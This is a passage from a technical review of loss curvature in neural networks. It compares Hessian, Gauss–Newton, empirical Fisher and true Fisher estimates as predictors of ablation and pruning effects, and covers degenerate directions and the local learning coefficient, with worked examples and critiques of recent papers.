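Training sometimes returned to the edge after a cut in the learning rate. After the rate fell to 70 percent of a 0.008 peak, 26 of the next 36 checkpoints were at the edge again. After it fell to 60 percent or less of a 0.002 peak, none were.

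Without the correction for negative curvature, the simulations would eventually diverge at any learning rate, even if the negative curvature were weak. This is because each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the stationary point by $1+\eta c$ along a direction with eigenvalue $-c$. As with the edge of stability, we can infer little from this about an ablation estimate, which uses the curvature only once.

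### Spectra of finished models

The choice of data may explain some disagreements about negative eigenvalues in fully trained models. *HessFormer* (2025) measured Pythia models on the Pile, their training dataset, and found that the negative eigenvalues disappeared with a larger sample. On a different dataset, large negative eigenvalues remained even as the sample grew.

The residual term may explain this. On familiar text, a model's probabilities are roughly right on average, so its errors tend to cancel across examples. On unfamiliar text, its errors can be systematic, and more data will not cancel them. This matters for interpretability because researchers often run ablations on prompts unlike ordinary training text. The result does not rule out small negative eigenvalues on the Pile, especially since Cai and colleagues found that the negative curvature weakened after the learning rate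 fell.

*Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) reports extremely large negative eigenvalues in OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open-weight model. The measurement used 64-token sequences from WikiText-2 and ten Lanczos steps without reorthogonalization. If the negative values are exaggerated, the small sample is a more likely cause than the lack of reorthogonalization, which usually produces duplicate eigenvalues and so is probably not the main problem.

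The paper treats the negative eigenvalues as a sign that the model has not memorised the text. That inference is sound if the eigenvalues are truly negative, because a perfect fit would make the residual term zero. But it does not show how far the model is from a perfect fit, and the paper calls the plot only indicative.

### Curvature or rounding in Qwen3-8B

Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré (2026), in *Probe-Space Preconditioning for Fast and Stable Zero-Order Training*, report curvatures of both signs, with sizes up to about $10^8$, in Qwen3-8B. They train models without backpropagation, by changing all the weights at once along a vector $z$ of random signs and measuring the loss. Their curvature estimate is

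$$\hat c = \frac{L(w+\epsilon z)-2L(w)+L(w-\epsilon z)}{\epsilon^2}.$$

They applied it to 8,000 random directions, with $\epsilon=10^{-4}$ and batches of 128 examples from a sentiment dataset, and concluded that the Hessian is indefinite. Their optimiser then shortens steps along directions of high curvature by dividing them by $|\hat c|^{0.1}$, or by 1 if that is larger. When $|\hat c|=10^8$, the step is about six times shorter, whether the curvature is positive or negative.

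Dividing by $\epsilon^2$ multiplies any error in the loss by $10^8$. If the loss is between 1 and 2, an error equal to the spacing between neighbouring 32-bit numbers produces a false curvature of about 12. The spacing in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, produces one of about 800,000. Rounding the loss could therefore account for many smaller values in the histogram, but a curvature of $10^8$ needs a numerator of 1, which is much too large to be a rounding error.

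The spread of the results, which reach as far as $10^8$ in both directions, is also hard to explain as curvature at the original weights. When $z$ is a vector of random signs, the variance of $z^\top Hz$ is at most twice the sum of the squared eigenvalues of $H$. To produce this spread, the Hessian would need either a typical eigenvalue size of roughly 200 across all 8 billion directions or a few eigenvalues in the millions. For comparison, the largest eigenvalue was 200 in the small CIFAR-10 network at the edge of stability with a learning rate of 0.01.

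The step is also longer than $10^{-4}$ suggests. Changing each of 8 billion weights by that amount moves the weight vector a distance of about 9. Chaubard and colleagues bound the error from higher-order terms by $\tfrac{\epsilon}{3}M\lVert z\rVert^3$, where $M$ bounds the third derivative. But $\lVert z\rVert^3$ is about $7\times10^{14}$ here, so the bound is useful only if $M$ is extremely small.

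Rounding the weights could cause larger errors than rounding the loss. The paper gives the size of a perturbation in bfloat16, and its memory figures imply two bytes per weight. If the weights are also in bfloat16, a weight near 0.05 can change only in steps of about 0.00024. The procedure adds 0.0001, subtracts 0.0002, then adds 0.0001 again. Where $z$ has a positive sign, both additions round to no change, but the subtraction moves the weight by a full step. The two measurements are then not symmetric, and the weight does not return to its starting value. Over many directions, the weights could drift away from the point where the central loss was measured.

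The histogram is therefore poor evidence about the Hessian of Qwen3-8B, whatever the source of the large values. Repeating the measurement with 32-bit weights and twice the step would help identify that source. If the loss is nearly quadratic over that distance, real curvature gives the same $\hat c$ at both step sizes, while a fixed error in the loss gives a quarter of the original value. Comparing $\hat c$ with Hessian-vector products along a few directions would also show whether the loss has that curvature at the original weights.

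## Empirical Fisher, true Fisher and Hessian as importance scores

Curvature-based pruning methods often replace the Hessian with a Fisher matrix, which needs only first derivatives and never has negative eigenvalues. This matrix can be either the true Fisher or the empirical Fisher, and the two can rank components differently.

### Where the labels come from

Let $g(x,y)$ be the gradient of $-\log p(y\mid x)$, the loss the model would have on input $x$ if $y$ were the correct label. The true Fisher averages over all possible labels, weighted by the model's own probabilities. The empirical Fisher uses only the label $y_n$ in the data:

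$$F = \frac1N\sum_n\sum_y p(y\mid x_n)\,g(x_n,y)\,g(x_n,y)^\top, \qquad \hat F = \frac1N\sum_n g(x_n,y_n)\,g(x_n,y_n)^\top .$$

Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) warn in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* that statisticians often use "empirical Fisher" for the matrix whose labels are sampled from the model's predictions, because its inputs come from a dataset. Readers therefore have to check whether a paper's labels come from the model or the dataset.

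Computing the true Fisher exactly takes one gradient per class for every example, which is practical for ten classes but not for a language model's vocabulary. The usual alternative is to sample one label per example from the model's predicted distribution. This gives an unbiased estimate and takes about as much computation as the empirical Fisher. Some implementations use the most likely label instead of a sampled one, which biases the estimate. With squared error, the most likely output is the prediction itself, so every gradient is zero.

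For either matrix, one has to square the gradient of each example separately before averaging. PyTorch, the most common deep learning library, normally returns only the combined gradient of a batch. As van de Ven (2025) reports in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, the popular libraries Avalanche and PyCIL square that combined gradient. Let $\bar g$ be the average gradient over the data and $C$ the covariance of single-example gradients. The expected result of squaring the average over a random batch of $b$ examples is

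$$\bar g\bar g^\top + \tfrac1b\,C \qquad\text{instead of}\qquad \hat F = \bar g\bar g^\top + C .$$

If the average gradient $\bar g$ is zero, a batch of 128 makes every entry 128 times too small, which does not affect the ranking. Otherwise, the average gradient gets 128 times as much weight relative to the covariance, and the ranking can change. Labels drawn from the model avoid this problem because their gradients average to zero for every input, so the only error is a factor of the batch size $b$. The same issue arises with language models within a single text, because the gradient of its total loss is a sum over token predictions.

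### Change in predictions and change in loss

For a softmax classifier with cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to the logits is $\pi - e_y$, where $\pi$ is the vector of predicted probabilities and $e_y$ has a 1 at label $y$ and zeros elsewhere. Averaging its outer product over labels drawn from $\pi$ gives

$$\sum_y \pi_y(\pi-e_y)(\pi-e_y)^\top = \operatorname{diag}(\pi)-\pi\pi^\top .$$

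The right side is also $H_z$, the second derivative of the loss with respect to the logits. Multiplying both sides of the equation by $J^\top$ on the left and $J$ on the right turns the left side into the true Fisher and the right side into $J^\top H_zJ$, which is the Gauss–Newton matrix, so the two matrices are equal. The empirical Fisher does not have this property.

The true Fisher also measures how much a small change in the weights alters the model's predictions:

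$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_w\,\|\,p_{w+\delta}\big) = \tfrac12\,\delta^\top F\,\delta + \text{higher-order terms}.$$

The KL divergence from the intact model is lowest at the intact weights, where its Hessian is exactly $F$. A quadratic estimate of the KL divergence caused by an ablation therefore requires only one of the four assumptions, that the step is small.

For the loss on the labels, the same expression omits the gradient and residual terms. Laurent and colleagues note that Optimal Brain Damage, when it uses the Gauss–Newton matrix and no gradient term, minimises the KL divergence rather than the change in loss. They add that Le Cun's group used the Gauss–Newton matrix in practice, although the published formula contains the Hessian. Removing a harmful component lowers the loss but still produces a positive KL divergence, so the two measures can have opposite signs.

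### The two matrices for a single logit

Suppose a classifier with two classes has one logit and gives probability $p$ to the correct label. The derivative of the loss with respect to the logit has size $1-p$ for the correct label and $p$ for the wrong one. The true Fisher is therefore

$$p(1-p)^2+(1-p)p^2 = p(1-p),$$

and the empirical Fisher is $(1-p)^2$. At $p=0.99$ they are 0.0099 and 0.0001, and at $p=0.1$ they are 0.09 and 0.81. The empirical Fisher is 99 times too small on the confident example and 9 times too large on the badly fitted one.

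The table shows the effect of an ablation that moves the logit by 2. A shift of −2 makes the correct label less likely. Each Fisher estimate is a curvature term, equal to half the squared shift times the corresponding matrix entry.

| $p$ before | Shift | True Fisher | Measured KL | Empirical Fisher | Gradient term + true Fisher | Measured loss change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | −2 | 0.020 | 0.042 | 0.0002 | 0.040 | 0.062 |
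| 0.10 | −2 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 1.62 | 1.98 | 1.91 |
| 0.10 | +2 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 1.62 | −1.62 | −1.51 |

In the second row, the empirical Fisher comes much closer to the loss change than the true Fisher, because the change depends mostly on the gradient and the empirical Fisher is the gradient squared. But squaring removes the sign, so the empirical Fisher gives the same positive estimate in the third row, where the loss falls. Adding the gradient term to the true Fisher gives the right sign and roughly the right size in all three rows.

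These errors can reverse the ranking of two components. Suppose removing component A lowers the logit by 2 on 100 confident examples, and removing component B does the same on one badly fitted example. Removing A raises the total loss by 6.2, and removing B raises it by 1.9. The true Fisher gives totals of 1.98 for A and 0.18 for B, which is the right order. The empirical Fisher gives 0.02 and 1.62, which reverses the order and scores A as almost useless even though it supports many correct predictions.

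Drawing labels at random corrects this bias but adds noise. At $p=0.99$, about 99 percent of the true Fisher comes from the rare draws of the wrong label. With 100 such examples, there is a 37 percent chance of drawing no wrong labels, which makes the estimate 0.0001, the same as the empirical Fisher. Estimating the Fisher for components used on examples the model predicts confidently therefore takes many draws or an exact calculation.

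The empirical and true Fisher agree on average if the model's predicted probabilities match the label frequencies. Among similar inputs where a class has predicted probability 0.9, the label should then be that class 90 percent of the time, and averaging the empirical Fisher over those labels gives the true Fisher.

### The criticism by Kunstner and colleagues

That agreement is the usual defence of the empirical Fisher. In 2014, *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* called the matrix considerably less useful than the true Fisher as a measure of curvature. Kunstner and colleagues later found that the defence holds only if the model can represent the true distribution of labels and there is enough data to recover it, so being near a minimum of the loss is not sufficient.

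They illustrated this with logistic regressions on 1,000 points. In one dataset the two classes had the same spread, as logistic regression assumes, and the empirical and true Fisher agreed at the minimum. In two others the assumption was false and the matrices differed, although these models classified at least 85 percent of points correctly, compared with 73 percent for the first. High accuracy is therefore not evidence that the empirical Fisher is close to the true one.

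Large networks can fail the second condition by fitting their training data almost perfectly, which drives the gradient on every example towards zero. In the extreme case, the two-weight network at $a=b=2$ fits its target exactly. The empirical Fisher is then zero, and so are the saliencies computed from it, but removing either weight raises the loss by 8. The Gauss–Newton matrix predicts that increase exactly. The difference is less extreme with cross-entropy, because the true Fisher also shrinks as the probability $p$ of the correct label approaches 1. It shrinks in proportion to $1-p$, whereas the empirical Fisher shrinks in proportion to $(1-p)^2$.

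Another defence is that the empirical Fisher is a kind of Gauss–Newton matrix. If the loss is split into $-\log$ and the probability of the label, keeping the curvature of the logarithm and dropping the curvature of the probability gives the empirical Fisher. Kunstner and colleagues accept the algebra but object that the dropped part need not become small as the fit improves. For the single logit, where $p$ is the probability of the label, the dropped part is $(1-p)(2p-1)$. At $p=0.99$ this is 0.0098, out of a total curvature of 0.0099.

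"Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent" suggests that methods based on the empirical Fisher may work in training because the empirical Fisher measures gradient noise. It also argues that the empirical Fisher has no computational advantage, since estimating the true Fisher with one label per input, sampled from the model, takes the same amount of computation. This is a strong reason to use the true Fisher in a new analysis.

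### Whether pruning needs accurate curvature

Singh and Alistarh (2020) answer in *WoodFisher* that the gradients of individual examples did not vanish in their trained networks, and that a few hundred samples were enough. They estimated the Hessian and the empirical Fisher of a small CIFAR-10 network on 100 examples each and saw the same structure at a different scale, even after only one pass through the training data. Multiplying the whole matrix by a constant does not change which weights a method prunes first, so pruning may not need accurate curvature.

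The argument holds only if the factor is about the same for all components. In the single-logit example, the factor is $(1-p)/p$, which varies from one data point to the next. The comparison in *WoodFisher* is visual, based on lightly smoothed pictures of the matrices, so it cannot show how consistent the factor is across components.

Their method inverts the empirical Fisher with a formula that adds one gradient at a time, then uses the inverse as Optimal Brain Surgeon does. They tested it on ResNet-50, an image network with 25.5 million parameters, using either the real labels or labels drawn from the model. The table gives ImageNet accuracy immediately after pruning, averaged over three seeds. The intact network's accuracy is about 76.1 percent.

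| Weights removed | Real labels (empirical Fisher) | Sampled labels (true Fisher) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76.10 | 76.16 |
| 40% | 75.22 | 75.31 |
| 60% | 69.21 | 69.29 |
| 70% | 48.35 | 48.74 |
| 80% | 5.48 | 5.77 |

Sampled labels do slightly better in every row, but the differences are at most 0.4 points and mostly within the variation between seeds. This supports the reply for pruning single weights across a whole network. The experiment is less informative about the two matrices in general, because both versions square gradients averaged over batches of 100 images. It also measures accuracy after adjusting the remaining weights, not the loss change from an ablation.

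Singh and Alistarh compared predicted and actual loss in three layers of ResNet-20, a small network. They moved the weights along the path that removes half of a layer's weights and adjusts the rest, and the prediction followed the actual loss closely in all three layers. However, the prediction depends on a damping constant that the researcher can adjust, so these results are modest evidence that the empirical Fisher has the right scale.

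Van de Ven (2025) compared five ways of computing the diagonal Fisher entries in continual learning, where a network learns several tasks in turn. Elastic Weight Consolidation uses these entries to reduce forgetting, penalising changes to each weight in proportion to its entry on earlier tasks. For each way of computing the entries, Van de Ven tuned the strength of the penalty and trained 30 networks on CIFAR-10 split into five tasks.

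| How the Fisher was computed | Final accuracy (± standard error) |
|---|---|
| Exact, all examples | 84.91 ± 0.65 |
| Exact, 500 examples | 84.57 ± 0.72 |
| One sampled label per example | 83.77 ± 0.72 |
| Empirical | 83.28 ± 0.77 |
| Empirical, squared batch gradients | 83.38 ± 0.66 |
| No penalty | 69.53 ± 1.34 |

Van de Ven concludes that computing the Fisher exactly is substantially better, and that using fewer examples is preferable to using a cruder formula. The order of the results fits that advice, but the gap between the exact and empirical Fisher is only about 1.6 standard errors if the runs are independent. On the easier MNIST version, all the methods except the one using 500 examples reached 99.1 percent. The best penalty strength for squared batch gradients was orders of magnitude larger than for the exact Fisher, as expected when the Fisher entries are far too small. Tuning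 the penalty strength hides errors of scale like this one, but an ablation estimate has no penalty strength to tune.

### Squared gradients in language models

Several 2026 papers rank parts of language models by squared gradients and leave out the size of the weights. *Less is MoE* (He, Zou et al., 2026) does this for Qwen1.5-MoE, a mixture-of-experts model, which passes each token through a few of its many small subnetworks. The paper scores each of the 1.35 million neurons in these subnetworks by summing the diagonal empirical Fisher over the neuron's weights, using 128 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. Zeroing the 12 highest-scoring neurons cut accuracy on GSM8K from 35.9 to 0.8 percent, while average accuracy on multiple-choice knowledge tests fell only from 59.8 to 56.7 percent.

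The empirical Fisher score clearly found neurons that matter, but a simpler score might have found them too. Their average activations were 7 to 450 times the median, and masking them reduced attention to the first token by about 70 percent in the middle layers. For whole subnetworks, the empirical Fisher did better than weight magnitude and two measures of how often or how strongly the model uses each subnetwork. He and colleagues also describe a neuron-level comparison with weight magnitude and the mean absolute gradient. That comparison omits the true Fisher, although they acknowledge that the bias of the empirical version may be non-negligible for a pretrained model.

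The score does not estimate the effect of a removal because it leaves out the weights. The curvature term for removing weight $i$ contains $w_i^2F_{ii}$, not $F_{ii}$ alone. In these neurons, multiplying one incoming set of weights by 10 and dividing the outgoing weights by 10 leaves the output unchanged. If the squared gradients for the two sets were both 1, they become 0.01 and 100. The neuron's score rises about fiftyfold, although the effect of removing it and the products $w_i^2F_{ii}$ stay the same.

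*The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps* (Salim, Rinartha and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of sum to score attention heads and neurons in Llama 3 models, alongside a first-order score that includes the weights. Salim and colleagues recomputed both scores after pruning and compared the surviving components' new rankings with their old ones. The rank correlation was 0.95 to 0.98 after removing 10 percent of the components and 0.69 to 0.77 after removing half. Components at the top and bottom of the ranking moved least. These results show how quickly the scores go out of date, but the paper does not compare the scores with measured loss changes, so it does not show whether even a stable ranking is accurate.

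*Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) does include the weight, but divides the predicted loss increase by the weight's size, so its score is proportional to $\hat F_{ii}|w_i|$. This can reverse the ranking of two weights. For example, a weight of 0.1 with a Fisher entry of 400 has a predicted loss increase of 2, while a weight of 1 with an entry of 30 has a predicted increase of 15. After the division, the scores are 20 and 15, so the method would delete the second weight first, although its predicted loss increase is larger. The method also estimates the Fisher from one small batch that it reuses throughout a run, so any peculiarity of that batch affects every round of pruning.

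### The diagonal of a whole head

Scores that add up diagonal entries have a further problem when the component is a whole head. For a set $C$ of weights, the full curvature term and its diagonal version are

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\Big[\Big(\sum_{i\in C}w_ig_i\Big)^2\Big] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tfrac12\,\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{i\in C}w_i^2g_i^2\Big],$$

where $\mathbb E$ is the average over examples and labels. The diagonal version squares each product before adding, so it cannot register whether the products reinforce or cancel one another.

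Consider a head with a two-dimensional internal output of $(1,1)$, which its output matrix converts into what the head writes. Suppose the loss has slope 1 along both dimensions of the written output, so the gradient of every entry in the matrix is 1. Two possible output matrices are

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

With the first matrix the head writes $(2,2)$, and with the second it writes $(0,0)$. The diagonal score is 2 for both. The full term is 8 for the first and 0 for the second, where 0 is correct because the head writes nothing. For a head with 49,152 output weights, the diagonal score can be up to 49,152 times smaller than the full term, and there is no limit on how many times larger it can be.

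*WoodFisher* reports that pruning ResNet-20 with a diagonal Fisher worked worse than removing the smallest weights once more than 30 percent of the weights were gone, even with 16,000 samples. Results improved steadily as the blocks kept from the matrix grew from 20 weights to whole layers. These experiments removed scattered single weights and adjusted the rest, so they show that interactions between weights matter, but not how large the approximation's error is when an entire head is ablated.

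Singh and Alistarh also propose a formula for removing a group of weights that includes the off-diagonal entries. Their derivation requires the group's weights to sum to zero instead of requiring each weight to become zero. The score is therefore proportional to the square of the weights' sum, so a filter with weights 1 and −1 would score zero however important it was. They left testing the formula to future work.

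An ablation estimate does not need the diagonal approximation. For a head's output weights $C$, the sum $\sum_{i\in C} w_ig_i$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to a gate that scales the head's output. The full Fisher term, including off-diagonal entries, is half the average square of this derivative. Activations, unlike weights, are separate for each example, so one backward pass over a batch gives every head's gate derivative on every example. If the labels are drawn from the model, half the average of the squared derivatives is an unbiased estimate of the true Fisher term. Molchanov and colleagues' squared-gradient score is similar, but it uses batch gradients and real labels.

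The same stored derivatives can also be used to estimate the effect of removing groups of heads. For two heads, adding their derivatives on each example before squaring gives the curvature term for removing both, including their interaction in the Gauss–Newton matrix. For BERT, this would give estimates for all 10,296 pairs of heads without further backward passes. Predicting the loss on the real labels also requires the gradient term, which takes one more pass with those labels.

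## Directions with zero curvature

A degenerate direction is a direction in weight space along which the curvature of the loss is zero. At a minimum of the loss the gradient is also zero, so the quadratic approximation predicts no change in the loss however far the weights move along such a direction, even if the curvature matrix is exact. This prediction is correct at any distance for some degenerate directions, but along others the loss is flat only near the trained weights, and a change as large as an ablation can increase it a lot.

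### Where degenerate directions come from

Many settings of the weights compute the same function. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) points out that the value and output matrices of an attention head affect its output only through their product. Multiplying one matrix by any invertible matrix and the other by its inverse therefore leaves the head's output unchanged. For a head with a 64-dimensional internal output, this gives $64^2 = 4{,}096$ directions with zero curvature at a minimum of the loss. Similarly, doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights doesn't change the network's output.

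Unused and duplicated neurons add more directions with zero curvature. If a neuron is off on every input, its outgoing weights can take any value without changing the loss. If two neurons have identical incoming weights, moving outgoing weight from one to the other also leaves the loss unchanged.

Bushnaq and colleagues describe three further sources but don't claim that the list is complete. One is linear dependence between the activations in a layer. For example, if one neuron's output always equals the sum of two others', a later neuron's input stays the same when its weight on the first increases by $t$ and its weights on the other two decrease by $t$. Another is linear dependence between the gradients that reach a layer, which means the layer's output can change along directions that later layers do not respond to. The last is a group of ReLU neurons that turn on for exactly the same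 examples. On those examples the group acts as a linear layer, so its weights have the same freedom as the two matrices of an attention head, as long as no neuron switches on or off.

### Straight and curved paths of equal loss

With duplicated neurons or dependent activations, the weights that change are all in one layer, and their effects cancel however far the weights move. When a symmetry changes weights in two layers at once, the output also contains the product of the two changes, so the path of equal loss curves and a step in a straight line leaves it.

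The two-weight network with loss $\tfrac12(ab-4)^2$ shows this at $a=b=2$. Every entry of the Hessian is 4, so its eigenvalues are 8 along $(1,1)$ and 0 along $(1,-1)$. Moving along the second direction to $(2+s,\,2-s)$ gives an output of $4-s^2$ and a loss of

$$\tfrac12\big((2+s)(2-s)-4\big)^2 = \tfrac12 s^4 .$$

At $s=0.1$ the loss is 0.00005. At $s=2$ the weight $b$ is zero and the loss has risen by 8, but the quadratic estimate is still 0.

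The true symmetry moves the weights along the curve $ab=4$, where the loss is zero. The tangent line at $(2,2)$ has direction $(1,-1)$, and the curve bends away from it. At $a=4$, $b$ is 1 on the curve and 0 on the line. The curve never reaches $b=0$, so rescaling cannot remove a weight.

Optimal Brain Surgeon deletes $b$ by taking the step from $(2,2)$ to $(4,0)$. The Hessian has no inverse here, but with the small constant that Hassibi and Stork add to the calculation, the compensating update raises $a$ to almost 4 and the predicted loss increase is almost zero. The actual increase is about 8. Deleting $b$ without changing $a$ raises the loss by about the same amount, and the quadratic estimate predicts that increase correctly. If $a$ and $b$ were instead the outgoing weights of two identical neurons, with output $a+b$, the same compensating step would leave the loss unchanged, and Optimal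 Brain Surgeon's prediction would be correct.

At a minimum of the loss, the third-order term along a degenerate direction must be zero, because a cubic term changes sign and would lower the loss on one side. The first nonzero term is therefore of fourth order or higher. For squared error and an exact fit, the fourth-order term depends on the second derivative of the output along the direction, $k$. A step of size $t$ changes the output by about $\tfrac12kt^2$ and raises the loss by about $\tfrac18k^2t^4$. In this example $k=-2$, which gives a rise of $\tfrac12t^4$.

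*The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) proves that at a non-singular point of the set of zero-loss weights, the degenerate directions are exactly the tangents to that set, so a path of zero loss starts in each of them. This can fail at a singular point. If the target in the two-weight network is 0 instead of 4, the loss is $\tfrac12a^2b^2$, which is zero on both axes. The axes cross at the origin, where the Hessian is zero and every direction is degenerate. But moving from the origin to $(t,t)$ raises the loss by $\tfrac12t^4$, and no path of zero loss starts in that direction.

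### Measuring complexity by volume

Counting the nonzero eigenvalues of the Hessian seems a natural way to find out how many weights a network really uses. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models with degenerate weights, uses volume instead. Watanabe defined a learning coefficient for a whole model in 2001, and Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted it to a single minimum. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is less than $\epsilon$ above the minimum. As $\epsilon$ shrinks towards zero,

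$$V(\epsilon) \propto \epsilon^{\lambda},$$

sometimes with an extra power of $\log(1/\epsilon)$. The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. A lower value means that more of the surrounding weight space has a low loss.

For the loss $w_1^2+w_2^2$, the low-loss region is a disc of radius $\sqrt\epsilon$. Its area is proportional to $\epsilon$, so $\lambda=1$. Each direction of positive curvature adds $\tfrac12$ to $\lambda$, and a direction that never affects the loss adds nothing. If there are no other kinds of direction, $\lambda$ is half the number of nonzero eigenvalues. The two-weight network at $a=b=2$ fits this rule. Its low-loss region is a strip around the curve $ab=4$ with a width proportional to $\sqrt\epsilon$, so $\lambda=\tfrac12$. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) gives a larger example, in which a change that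 fixes three more parameters raises $\lambda$ from 7 to 8.5.

The rule fails if even one degenerate direction is not the start of a path of equal loss. For the loss $w^4$, the interval where the loss is below $\epsilon$ has width proportional to $\epsilon^{1/4}$, so $\lambda=\tfrac14$. For $\tfrac12a^2b^2$ at the origin, $\lambda=\tfrac12$. The Hessian is zero in both cases, so counting its nonzero eigenvalues would suggest that the weights have no effect on the loss.

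The sizes of the eigenvalues are also a poor guide to complexity, because they depend on how the weights are scaled. The two-weight network's nonzero eigenvalue is 8 at $(2,2)$ and 17 at $(4,1)$, although the network computes the same output at both. The coefficient is $\tfrac12$ at both points, and Lau and colleagues prove that no smooth, invertible change of variables changes it.

A coefficient that summarises all directions in the limit of tiny losses cannot predict the effect of a particular ablation. Bushnaq and colleagues make it more useful for interpretability by keeping the loss threshold $\epsilon$ finite. They call twice this coefficient the effective parameter count. They also replace the training loss with a behavioural loss, the mean squared difference between the outputs of the altered and original networks. The original network is always at a minimum of this loss, even if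 its training never converged.

The paper's example is the loss $c^2w^2+w^4$ with a small $c$. The learning coefficient is $\tfrac12$ at very small losses, where the quadratic term dominates, and $\tfrac14$ at larger losses, where the quartic term dominates. The paper puts the changeover at a loss of about $c^{1/4}$, which appears to be a mistake, because the two terms are equal at $w=c$, where the loss is $2c^4$. With $c=0.1$, the changeover is at a loss of 0.0002, so almost any ablation worth measuring would be in the quartic range. Moving $w$ from 0 to 1 raises the loss by 1.01, but the quadratic estimate of the increase is 0.01.

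Bushnaq and colleagues do not fix a value for $\epsilon$, but they suggest using the variation between training runs for some purposes. For an ablation study, it would be sensible to use the size of the measured loss changes.

### Removing low-curvature weights from a language model

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tested what the low-curvature parts of a model do by removing them. They used K-FAC, which approximates the true Fisher of a weight matrix $W$ by combining two smaller matrices. The first is built from the activations that enter $W$, and the second from the gradients at its output, computed with labels sampled from the model. Each pair of an eigenvector $v_j$ of the first matrix (eigenvalue $\alpha_j$) and an eigenvector $u_i$ of the second (eigenvalue $\gamma_i$) defines one component of $W$, with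 curvature $\gamma_i\alpha_j$.

One experiment on OLMo-2 7B ranked the components of two MLP matrices in each of three late layers by curvature. It kept the highest-curvature components that together made up 60 percent of the total curvature and set the rest to zero. The table shows how much of its original performance the model kept on several kinds of task.

| Task | Performance kept |
|---|---|
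| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Questions about facts from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Exact recitation of memorised text | 3–16% |

On one problem about sheep, the edited model repeated the original model's reasoning word for word but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. On factual recall, accuracy fell most for rare facts. It dropped by 78 percent on naming companies' chief executives but hardly changed on the most common kinds of fact.

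Perplexity on ordinary text rose from 19.04 to 22.84, an increase of 0.18 in the average loss per token. To say whether this agrees with the low curvature, one needs the predicted increase, which for a single matrix is

$$\tfrac12\sum_{(i,j)\ \text{removed}} \gamma_i\,\alpha_j\,\big(u_i^\top W v_j\big)^2 .$$

Merullo and colleagues had every quantity in this sum but seem not to have compared it with the measured loss. The predicted increase may not be tiny, because the removed components have low curvature individually but together hold up to 40 percent of the total curvature. If the weights were spread evenly over all components, the formula would predict an increase about 40 percent as large as that from deleting the matrices entirely. A rise of 0.18 is therefore weak evidence for or against the quadratic approximation.

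Recitation can collapse even when the average change is small. Merullo and colleagues explain that a memorised passage can depend on directions that are sharp for that passage but flat for nearly everything else. Suppose a direction has a curvature of 100 on one example in 10,000 and zero on the others. Its average curvature is 0.01, so the quadratic estimate for a step of length 1 is 0.005 on average but 50 on that example. Predicting the effect on memorised text therefore requires the curvature on that text.

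Exact recitation is also a very sensitive measure. If a model had an independent 93 percent chance of getting each of a passage's 48 tokens right, it would recite the whole passage only about 3 percent of the time. The loss on the memorised passages would better measure the damage from the edit.

It is also unclear how much of the result depends on curvature. Deleting small singular values of the weight matrices, which needs no gradients, cut recitation to 3.0 percent. The curvature method cut it to 3.4 percent at almost the same perplexity. The curvature method did better in an image model trained with some deliberately wrong labels. It raised accuracy on new images from 67.0 to 71.7 percent, while the singular-value method raised it to 67.8 percent.

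The method in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) searches for directions in weight space that are degenerate on only part of the data, meaning they can be ablated on those inputs without changing the output. Because the method doesn't average over the whole dataset, a direction that matters for a single fact can count as important on the few inputs that use it.

### Eigenvalues that are small but not zero

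In practice, however, measured Hessian eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero. *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks* (Kühn and Rosenow, 2026) traces most of the small ones to symmetries that the activation function breaks slightly. A two-layer linear network with 20 inputs, 20 hidden units and 3 outputs has 460 weights. At a minimum of the loss, 400 of its eigenvalues are zero, because inserting any invertible matrix and its inverse between the layers leaves the output unchanged. When Kühn and Rosenow gradually turned the linear units into ReLUs, the 20 directions that each rescale a single neuron stayed exactly flat, and most of the other 380 acquired a small positive curvature.

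The same pattern appeared in a ReLU network with 410,880 weights, trained on CIFAR-10 images rescaled so that only 100 directions of the input varied substantially. A linear version of this network should have only 900 directions of high curvature, and the 5,000 sharpest eigenvectors of the real network covered about 95 percent of those. The remaining eigenvectors therefore lie almost entirely along directions that are flat, or nearly flat, in the linear version. Symmetries account for 383,232 of these directions, and inputs with little variation account for the other 26,748. On the original images, the boundary between the high-curvature directions and the flat or nearly flat ones was less sharp.

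Some weight directions are flat because their inputs vary little in the training set, so they are flat only on similar data. Gauss–Newton curvature grows with the square of the input, so if a researcher's prompts vary 10 times as much along one of those input directions, the curvature of the weights applied to it is about 100 times as high.

Eigenvalues can also be nonzero because the network isn't at a minimum. A symmetry guarantees a zero eigenvalue of the Hessian only where the gradient is zero. In the two-weight network with $a=b=c$, the eigenvalue along $(1,-1)$ is $4-c^2$. This is 1 at $c=\sqrt3$, the value reached with weight decay in an earlier example, and −5 at $c=3$. The Gauss–Newton matrix has a zero eigenvalue along $(1,-1)$ in both cases, because moving in that direction does not change the output to first order.

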